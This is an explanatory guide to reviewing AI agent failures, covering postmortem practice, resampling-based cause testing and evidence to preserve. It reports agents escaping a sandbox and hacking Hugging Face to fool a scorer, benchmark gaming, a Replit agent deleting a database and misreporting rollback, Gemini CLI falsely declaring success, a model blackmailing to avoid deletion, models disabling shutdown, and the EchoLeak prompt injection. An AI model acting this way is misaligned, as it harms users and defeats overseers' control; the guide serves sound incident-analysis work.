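# Post-incident review for AI agent failures

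## What a post-incident review is, and what an AI agent adds to it

After a system fails, the people responsible for it hold a post-incident review to establish what happened, why, and what must change. Software engineers usually call the written result a postmortem. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and run in a loop. An agent can take actions such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending a payment, then use the result to choose its next step. Reviewers can apply most of the older practice to an agent's failure, but parts of it rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

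### The conventional review

Google's site reliability engineers keep the company's large services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of their first book, describes a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to contain it, its root causes and the follow-up actions that should prevent a repeat.

Google's *Example Postmortem* shows the form completed for an invented outage. Someone discovers a lost Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search service rises 88-fold, and the service goes down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The minute-by-minute timeline shows the outage beginning at 14:54, alarms reaching an engineer at 14:55, the engineer declaring an incident at 15:01, and the outage ending at 16:00. The surge in traffic triggered the outage, but the underlying cause was an old resource leak. Each search for a word missing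 from the index used up a little of a resource and never released it, too slowly for anyone to notice at normal load, and the new sonnet contained such a word. The postmortem lists nine corrective actions, each with a named owner.

The term "root cause" suggests that an incident has a single cause. "Contributing factor" is a safer term for any condition that made the incident possible, more likely or worse. In the sonnet outage, the leak and the engineers' lack of practice with cascading failures were both contributing factors.

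Weak reviews tend to fail in their corrective actions. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, compares a bad and a good postmortem of one real outage. The bad one proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good one gives every action an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check, such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines disappears.

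Security teams have their own guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which is the third revision of SP 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide advises responders to establish the sequence of events and the assets involved in each, to look for the vulnerabilities and threat actors behind them, and to search for underlying or systemic causes. Responders should protect the integrity of their records and finish with an after-action report. Lessons should often be shared as soon as someone finds them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months.

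Google's reviewers also write blamelessly. They identify causes without indicting any person or team, and assume that everyone involved meant well and acted properly on the information they had. Google warns that engineers who fear public shaming may hide the facts reviewers need to prevent a recurrence. The practice came from healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. A blameless review still describes the decision that led to the outage, but it also explains why that decision looked reasonable at the time. The reason is usually something an organisation can fix.

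The evidence that post-incident reviews work comes mostly from Google itself, but the outage in the workbook gives a specific example. Maintenance software was retiring one rack of machines. It wiped the disks, then failed at a later step, and engineers ran it again. The list of machines to wipe was now empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Reinstalling them took two days. Google reports that when a similar incident happened three years later, the corrective actions from the first had greatly reduced its speed and reach.

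### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical case, a small online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer named Ana Moreno writes that her kettle arrived broken.

The model is the trained network at the centre. It takes in text and produces text, and on its own it can do nothing else. Around it is the scaffold, ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Everything the model reads at a given step is its context: here the shop's refund policy, Moreno's message and descriptions of two tools, one for finding customers and one for paying them. Credentials are the keys with which those tools open the customer database and the payment account. The agent also has a memory, a file of notes that it writes in one run and that the scaffold loads into later ones. (A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from first input to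 stop. The transcript is the recorded sequence of a run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results.)

The model requests a search for "Moreno". The tool returns two customers, and the agent refunds the first, who never bought a kettle. It then saves a note that the first search result is the right customer. Later runs load the note, and over nine days forty refunds go to the wrong customers.

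A review that records only "the AI picked the wrong person" misses the contributing factors outside the model. The search tool returned names without order numbers, the policy didn't cover customers who share a name, the credentials allowed payments to people with no open complaint, and the note carried one bad guess into every later run. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach finds "model-only explanations weak" because security, tools, identity, orchestration and context all sit around the model.

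### What counts as an incident

For an agent, an incident is an event in which its behaviour causes harm or crosses a boundary set for it, such as an instruction, a policy or a technical limit. A near miss is an event that could have done either but did not. If the payment company had rejected the first refund because the stranger's card had expired, the agent would have behaved the same way, but the shop would have been lucky. Google's template has a heading for such cases, "Where we got lucky".

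*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares other definitions of an incident, which differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU AI Act both require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The paper treats the border between incident and near miss as an open problem, and notes that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely. A boundary test settles part of the problem by classifying an event as an incident if the agent got past a limit,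 even if nobody was harmed, and as a near miss if the agent tried and failed.

Three neighbouring things are easy to confuse with an agent incident:

- An ordinary bug is a defect in code, and it can sit there for years without any event. If the shop's search tool sorts customers wrongly, that is a bug. Once the agent pays someone because of it, there is an incident, with the bug as a contributing factor.
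- A wrong answer is a false or poor output. If the agent tells Moreno that she has sixty days to return the kettle when she has thirty, the shop has a quality problem. It has an incident if she relies on the answer and loses her money.
- In a breach by an outsider, a person with no right to be there gets in and does the damage. A thief who steals the payment key and issues refunds has not caused an agent failure, even if the key was the agent's. A thief who plants instructions in a support ticket, which the agent then follows, has caused a breach and an agent incident at once.

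The hard case is an agent that deletes data it was permitted to delete. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two examples. In the first, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, after the user had told it to change nothing. In the second, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and each move into the missing folder destroyed a file. The agent then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared that stage complete.

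In both cases the agent had the technical access it used. The Replit deletion is still plainly an incident, because an instruction is a boundary even when the credentials don't enforce it. The user later recovered his data with a rollback, which reduced the harm but doesn't make the event a near miss.

The Gemini case is harder because the user had asked for the moves and nobody had forbidden them. Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US federal law, under which an incident jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority" or violates a law, a security policy or similar rules. The agent arguably did neither. Every example Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker, and the lost files would probably count only as an "adverse event", their wider class. Google lists data loss of any kind among its common triggers for a postmortem. Google's rule is better for agents, because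 the user permitted the commands on the understanding that his files would survive them. A company that used only the security definition as a trigger could fail to review data loss caused by its own agent.

The owner may ask for a deletion, get exactly what they asked for, and regret it a week later. The definition still covers this if someone needed the data, because there was harm. The review will be short and will probably trace the deletion to the request and stop there. Calling something an incident means that people should look into it, without assigning fault.

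Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. The shop had forty wrong refunds in forty runs. For a review, it makes sense to treat them as one incident, since they share the note in memory and the same fix would stop them all.

### The Hugging Face incident

In one unusually well-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model that it did not intend to release. Starting on 8 July, agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers of Hugging Face's dataset server, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.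 OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. A technical timeline followed on 27 July and, according to the security vendor Elastic, reconstructed more than 17,000 events. OpenAI's technical report and an outside report both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

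Hugging Face and OpenAI needed different reviews of the same three days, because for Hugging Face this was a breach by an outsider and for OpenAI it was an agent incident.

### What carries over, and what does not

Reviewers of an agent failure need the same basic elements as reviewers of any other incident: a timeline, a measure of impact, contributing factors, and corrective actions with owners and checkable end states. They still do best to decide in advance which events trigger a review, adding to Google's list of triggers any case where an agent crosses a boundary, even if no harm results.

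A review of an agent failure should still avoid blaming the people involved. Someone at the shop gave the agent a payment key that was too broad, and the review needs that person to explain why. The same principle can apply between organisations, because reviewers lose information when a company keeps them out, much as they do when an engineer stays silent. METR worried that its report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The drawback is that an outside reader cannot tell which passages were changed as a result.

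The blameless assumption of good intentions has no use for the agent itself, because reviewers do not need to encourage it to be open and have no grounds for trusting its account. For example, the Replit agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

Reviewers also can't reproduce an agent's failure as reliably. Google's disk-wiping software would have treated an empty list the same way every time, so engineers could find the faulty rule and correct it. An agent that refunded the wrong customer may refund the right one when given the same ticket again. Much of what influenced the agent is also prose, such as a policy, a customer's message or an old note, which engineers won't find by searching the source code.

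Some of the causes may also lie in how the developer trained the model. METR has called for investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data, for instance to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. The Decoder reports that METR would also welcome ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. The Google and NIST texts include nothing comparable, and a company that uses another developer's model could not do this work itself.

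Reviewers of an agent failure therefore have six questions to answer as part of a conventional review. A few have counterparts in older guidance, such as the detection entry in Google's template and the principle of least privilege in the NIST guide.

1. How long did the failure last before someone able to act recognised it as a failure? At the shop, nine days of refunds went out first.
2. Which guardrails, the automatic safeguards that block, change or flag what an agent does, examined the harmful actions, and what did they miss?
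3. What did the agent's credentials, tools and network access let it do, and how much of that did the task need? Refunding kettles does not require the power to pay people who never complained.
4. Was the model's context complete, current, from known sources and free of unauthorised instructions? The note about search results was none of the shop's doing, and no one had checked it.
5. At what point could a person have approved, stopped or escalated the agent's activity?
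6. Which other agents, shared systems and third parties did the failure reach? If the shop's stock-keeping agent reads the refund records, it has been ordering replacements for kettles that never broke.

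## How variable model behaviour changes the search for causes

Engineers usually find the cause of a software failure by reproducing it, changing one thing and checking that the failure has gone. Suppose the shop's reviewers run Ana Moreno's ticket twenty times, and each time the agent refunds the right customer. They may have the right input but need more runs to see the failure.

### Where the variation comes from

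A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one, so the same input should give the same output.

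Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

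Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic therefore changes the last digits of a calculation. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on different text.

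When the researchers switched to code that keeps the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that runs its own model could accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model may not have that choice. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that current frontier models may not even accept a temperature setting.

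An agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. If the shop has gained a third customer called Moreno since the failure, a rerun would give the model a different list. Saving a copy of the environment helps, but the copy can be subtly wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools fail at random. They restored the snapshots and continued each run with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream that determined which tool calls failed. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in every state, so a reviewer who compared only the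 copies would have missed the problem. However, the final scores never differed, and nobody has measured how much such an error would affect a real model's choices.

Finally, the agent itself may have changed since the failure. A provider can put a new version of a model behind the same name, and someone at the shop can reword the refund policy. Thinking Machines Lab points out that even a different graphics processor or software version can alter the numerical results. Unless the shop recorded which versions it was using, its reviewers may be re-running a different agent without knowing.

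### Replay, re-execution and resampling

"Re-running the agent" can mean three procedures, and they answer different questions.

In exact replay, the reviewer feeds the model's recorded outputs and the recorded tool results back through the scaffold without calling the model. The scaffold is ordinary code, so it should behave as it did before. In the Gemini CLI case, a replay could show what text the scaffold returned to the model after the command to create the folder failed. It couldn't show whether the model would carry on after the failure a second time, because the replay reuses the model's recorded decision.

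Re-execution gives the agent the original task again and reruns every step. This measures how often the agent fails at the task, which helps a company decide how urgent the problem is. It is a poor way to find a cause because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Many runs will also take another route and never reach the state in which the failure occurred.

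In resampling, the reviewer uses the run's record to restore everything the model had read just before the step in question, then has the model generate its next action many times. This gives an estimate of how likely the original action was in that context. It doesn't measure how often the agent reaches that context, so reviewers may also need re-execution.

If the reviewer lets each resampled run continue to the end, a harmless early step can also look like a cause. Suppose the shop's agent greets the customer, searches, picks a name and pays. Resampling the greeting will make some of the failed runs succeed because the agent picks a name again later, even though the greeting had nothing to do with the failure. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome, after which the failure is settled. At the shop, this would be the choice of a name,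 one step before the harmful payment. So far Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with causes planted in them.

Resampling also requires more from an organisation than reading a transcript. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a research post on investigating such cases, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum needed. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. Someone must also still have access to the model. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

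The effort is worthwhile because reading transcripts alone is unreliable. Shah puts the best accuracy at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the step that caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that labels assigned by reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

### How many re-runs a rare failure needs

Let *p* be the probability that a run fails, and suppose that runs are independent. One run avoids the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a reviewer needs this to fall to 5%:

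(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a reviewer needs 29 independent runs if it occurs in 10% of runs, 299 if it occurs in 1%, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. For small failure rates, the number of runs needed is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate.

Twenty clean runs are therefore weak evidence about a rare failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is an 82% chance that all twenty runs will go well. At the 95% level, twenty clean runs are compatible with any failure rate up to about 14%. A reviewer could see twenty correct refunds in a row even if one in eight refunds involved a wrong payment, which would be a serious problem for a shop.

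Resampling from partway through a run can reduce the number of runs needed to reproduce a failure. Suppose that only 1% of runs reach a certain dangerous state, but the model fails in 60% of those runs. Then 0.6% of all runs fail this way, and a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs 498 runs from the beginning but only 4 from the dangerous state.

Repeating a run won't reproduce a failure if the re-run lacks whatever made the failure likely. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents as 108 offline test environments and ran agents on five current models three times in each. In 51 of the environments, nothing went wrong in any of the fifteen or so runs. By their calculation, fifteen clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20%. Older or weaker models reproduced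 23 of the 51 without any change to the environment. Another 16 failed as reported after revisions, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the public report had left out. The other 12 never failed. Current models seem to have stopped making the mistakes in the 23 cases, which may reflect real progress, but a reviewer would have been wrong to take the clean runs as proof that the original incidents couldn't have happened.

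A large fleet of agents will regularly produce rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a company with 10,000 runs a day should expect ten failures a day. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs is 95%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, so something very unlikely for a single agent could well have happened in at least one of them. The runs also weren't independent. METR found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, which a calculation that assumes independent runs would not predict.

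### Testing a cause by changing one thing

Once reviewers can reproduce a failure some of the time, they can look for what makes it more or less frequent. They remove or alter one input, resample many times, and compare the failure rates.

At the shop, reviewers pick one of the later tickets, from a customer who shares his name with someone else. By then the agent was loading its own note that the first search result is the right customer. The reviewers restore the context just before the agent picks a name and resample 200 times under each of five conditions. (The numbers are invented.)

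| What the model reads | Wrong customer, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 124 | 62% |
| The note deleted | 18 | 9% |
| The note replaced by one of equal length about delivery times | 21 | 10.5% |
| The note kept, order numbers added to the search results | 6 | 3% |
| The note deleted and order numbers added | 0 | 0% |

Deleting the note lowers the rate by 53 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 45 to 61), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The replacement note controls for prompt length, which might also affect the model. The rate stays near 10% with the replacement, so the content of the original note mattered.

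Adding order numbers lowers the rate by 59 points, even with the bad note in place. The two effects add up to 112 points, when there were only 62 to remove, because either change on its own prevents most of the failures and so many are counted twice. Shah divides credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over every possible order of making the changes. Deleting the note lowers the rate by 53 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 28. The average for adding order numbers is 34, so the two shares sum to 62. The raw table is more useful for a review because it shows what would remain after each fix.

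The same comparison takes many more runs when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one, reviewers would need about 4,700 runs under each condition.

Wang and colleagues built test environments based on real incidents. Each contains the hazard blamed in a public report, and nearly all have a matching control without it. For the Replit deletion, they built a code repository whose tests use the live database, and a control whose tests use a temporary one. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the environments, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between environments explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. This is a good reason to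 examine an agent's surroundings before blaming the model. However, all five models were current, and the older models' failures suggest that a wider range of models would have shown a bigger difference.

They also took 208 harmful runs, went back to the first harmful step in each, and had the same model choose again five times with the context unchanged and five times with each single edit. In 118 of the runs, at least one edit removed the harm. Most often the cause was that the task had asked for the harmful step or that the model had never seen the hazard. The true number is probably higher, because their test requires a clear difference between the two sets of results, which with five tries each means a drop from five harmful choices to none.

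One experiment concerns the start of the Hugging Face incident. Seventy agents worked on tasks that half of them couldn't finish, because their decryption keys had gone to other agents by mistake. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of them posted, although the board was still running. The result suggests that the listing matters a great deal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because agents could influence one another through their posts. The agents also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, and the experiment left out the escape and the intrusion.

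Under a less demanding rule, a step is causal if changing it ever rescues the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which one successful replacement out of several is enough. This is reasonable when a program can re-execute the later steps deterministically, as *CausalFlow* does where possible. But if a model has to choose those steps again, some runs will succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning the agent without guidance repaired 6.9% of failures. At that rate, ten useless replacements would produce at least one success about half the time.

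### Model forensics

The experiments above show which inputs made a failure likely. When an agent does something alarming, such as deleting the code that monitors it, reviewers also want to know whether the model misunderstood the situation or knowingly acted against its user's wishes. The right fix depends on the answer. Requiring approval for destructive commands may be enough if the model was confused, but a model deliberately evading oversight might find a way around that. Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics.

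*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour seemed to have a benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false and defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic, in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the material for instructions planted by an attacker, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. The behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

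In a third, less reassuring case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test where it faced deletion. When researchers removed a sentence in the prompt urging the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%. The sentence was plainly a major cause, but it can't explain the remaining 18%, which is still a high rate. The ten cases were also chosen to support a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour turns out to be innocent. "Benign" also describes only the model's motives, and the damage is the same whatever they are.

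*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, without assuming that it is accurate, and then test those explanations by editing the environment. Nobody can look up the true motive, so the paper relies on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add a type checker (a tool that looks for a certain kind of coding error) to a software library and commit a small file. It might have to fix hundreds of existing errors first, or it could bypass the check against its instructions, which it did in 13% of runs. The investigators reasoned that if the model was avoiding effort, it would bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. They then described the situation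 to the model as someone else's. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. They also let the model choose how closely a reviewer would look at its work, and it was no more likely to choose the narrower review in runs where it bypassed the check. They concluded that the model was avoiding effort, but that they had no substantial evidence that it knew its developer would disapprove. They were cautious about this last point because the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

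Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it realises it is in an evaluation. A reconstructed incident is an evaluation, so in any re-run, a model that recognises this may not repeat its original behaviour.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose main client was using its product for surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical concerns from the documents cut this to 35%, and removing several factors together cut it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it did once other factors had been removed. A reviewer who tested only single changes would have ruled out the country as a cause.

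### Whether a probabilistic failure has a root cause

Some people would say that all this effort misses something basic: a system that behaves probabilistically has no root causes to find. The argument goes like this:

1. A root cause is a condition that makes a failure happen. The failure follows whenever the condition is present, and stops when someone removes it.
2. The same model, given the same context, sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't.
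3. So nothing in the model or its context made this particular run fail.
4. What stays the same from run to run is only how often the failure occurs.
5. A review can therefore report a failure rate, but not a root cause.

The second premise is true in practice. The variation has physical causes, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, but they are of little use to a reviewer. Even if the shop learned that a particular batch size had led its agent to choose the wrong Moreno, a different size might cause the same error the next day.

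The first premise is the weak one, because it would rule out causes that engineers readily accept. In Google's fictional outage, the resource leak had been in the software long before the surge in traffic, and engineers would still call it a cause.

A more useful definition is that a cause is whatever raises the failure rate. Wang and colleagues write the effect of a hazard *H* on a harm *h* as

τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)],

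which is the rate of harm with the hazard minus the rate without it. The "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out, instead of comparing runs that happened to differ. A report that blames *H* is correct, for a given model, if τ is greater than zero. For the shop's note, τ is 53 points. The definition does let in a great many causes. Giving the agent a payment tool raises the rate of wrong payments too, so reviewers still have to judge which causes are worth removing.

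A good objection to this is that a rate across many runs doesn't explain why this customer's own refund went to somebody else, which is what he wants to know. Even without the note, the agent would have picked the wrong name 9% of the time, and his refund may have been one of those cases.

Out of every 100 runs with the note, 62 fail. At most 9 of those would have failed without it, so the note was necessary for at least 53 of the 62 failures, or 85%. If the other tickets were similar, the note was necessary for at least 34 of the 40 wrong refunds. The reviewers can't tell which ones, and for most purposes they don't need to, though a court deciding a single customer's claim might need to know whether that customer's refund was among them.

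The note can't have caused the first wrong refund, because it didn't exist yet. If Moreno's ticket was like the later one, the agent had about a 9% chance of picking the wrong customer, and order numbers in the search results would have removed most or all of that risk. The missing order numbers are a cause by the same definition, even though the agent would usually have picked the right customer without them.

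Of the 208 harmful runs that Wang and colleagues resampled, 14 were rare slips, which the model seldom repeated from the same point. There may be no further cause to find for the model's choice in such a case, and a reviewer can put it down to chance. The reviewer should then ask why one bad choice was enough to cause harm.

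## Reconstructing the run and its causes

Reviewers can re-run an agent to confirm or rule out a suspected cause, but they first need possible causes to test and a record of what the agent read and did.

### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are features an agent brings to every job: its training data and feedback, learning methods, scaffold, and system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors depend on the particular job, such as how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could find. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled a step. It may have overlooked information (observation), misunderstood what it saw (understanding), chosen badly (decision-making) or carried out the action badly (execution).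 These terms describe visible behaviour and don't imply that agents think as people do.

Cognitive errors come just before the harm in the causal chain, and the other two groups of causes help to explain them. A finding such as "the agent misread the request" is therefore incomplete, and reviewers still have to ask what in the agent's training or surroundings made the misreading likely.

The Gemini CLI agent, for example, kept moving files after the command to create the destination folder had failed. If the scaffold never passed the error message to the model, the main fault was a system factor. If the message arrived but the agent overlooked it, the agent made an error of observation. If the agent took the message to mean that the folder already existed, it made an error of understanding. The user loses the same files in every case, but an engineer might repair the scaffold in one case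 and reword the error message in another.

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of record and mark which groups of causes each one can help to identify. This is a condensed version:

| Cause under investigation | Useful records |
|---|---|
| System factors | Logs from each part of the scaffold, including its filters; system documentation and change logs; the scaffold's code |
| Contextual factors | The user's prompt; web pages and other outside material; each tool's version, access requirements, state and errors |
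| Any of the three, including cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning; its responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers; the model version and settings; access to the model itself |

The list is too strict in counting the user's prompt as evidence about contextual factors only, because reviewers also need the prompt to show that an agent misread a request.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

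The system factor was a scaffold that didn't filter out the malicious instructions or stop the confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was that strangers could send text to the inbox Copilot read. The cognitive error may have been failing to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognising them as malicious and complying anyway. Clearer marking of outside text would help with the first error but might not help with the second. Outsiders can't tell which error occurred, because the public record lacks the logs and the model's reasoning. It also lacks the details of Microsoft's defences, so they can't judge how well the patch addressed the cause.

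The framework draws on older methods for studying human error, including the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from aviation. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Cognitive errors correspond roughly to unsafe acts, and contextual factors to preconditions. The newer framework has no separate group for supervision or organisation, although some of their effects would show up as system factors. At the online shop, a manager may have approved the agent's broad payment key without asking what it allowed. HFACS clearly covers that kind of decision, and reviewers who use the three groups should add a group that does.

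### What to save in the first hours

Evidence from an agent's run can disappear quickly, and the people containing the incident may destroy it by restarting machines or reinstalling software. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken control of an internal server that supplied its agents with software packages. The company took the server offline and preserved its storage. The next day it started a new server, which held none of the messages that agents had left on the old one.

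Logs may also be routinely deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the company to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. Because complete logs contain personal information, they suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the fuller one on request.

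A company should save the following before it cleans up:

- **The exact model version and its settings.** Reviewers can't resample a model that they can't identify or run. METR couldn't query the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.
- **Every prompt**, including the system prompt and anything that arrived during the run and worked as an instruction. The agents in the Hugging Face incident started with tasks from OpenAI and later took assignments from one another.
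- **The full context at each step.** Many scaffolds shorten a long context by replacing the older part with a summary. The saved conversation may then differ from what the model had in front of it when it acted.
- **Tool calls and their results, each with its own timestamp.** OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run, so METR had to estimate when each action took place.
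- **The agent's memory**, copied before another run can change it. The shop's reviewers need to know on which day the agent wrote its note about search results, and whether it edited the note later.
- **A list of the credentials the agent held or found, and what each one allowed.** Responders should record this before they revoke anything. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach. This helped to show that the two companies were investigating the same incident.
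- **The output of every monitor and guardrail**, including alerts that someone dismissed. Without it, reviewers can't tell whether a monitor missed the behaviour or a person overlooked the warning.

A company that keeps only an agent's final output may not notice that anything went wrong. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into a program through one specified flaw and return a hidden string as proof. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the strings without using the flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring didn't involve reading the transcripts, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting one of these generated strings. Its final answer would have looked the same as that of an agent that had used the flaw.

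### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. METR had this reasoning for about 1,300 transcripts, and it changes the explanation of the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their reasoning shows that they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected such a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI wasn't using one. In the terms of Ezell and colleagues, the agents made an error of understanding, and the ExploitGym paper was a contextual factor in it. A reviewer who saw only the agents' actions would probably conclude that they broke in to steal answers, though many of them already had a way to produce the answers.

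METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in transcripts from other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, but METR says that the two often overlapped and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI describes the same agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts are compatible on which motives were present but differ on which mattered most, and METR's evidence on that point is suggestive at best.

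The agents' reasoning gives clearer evidence that they understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A misunderstanding of the rules therefore probably doesn't explain the hacking, and clearer instructions alone probably wouldn't prevent it.

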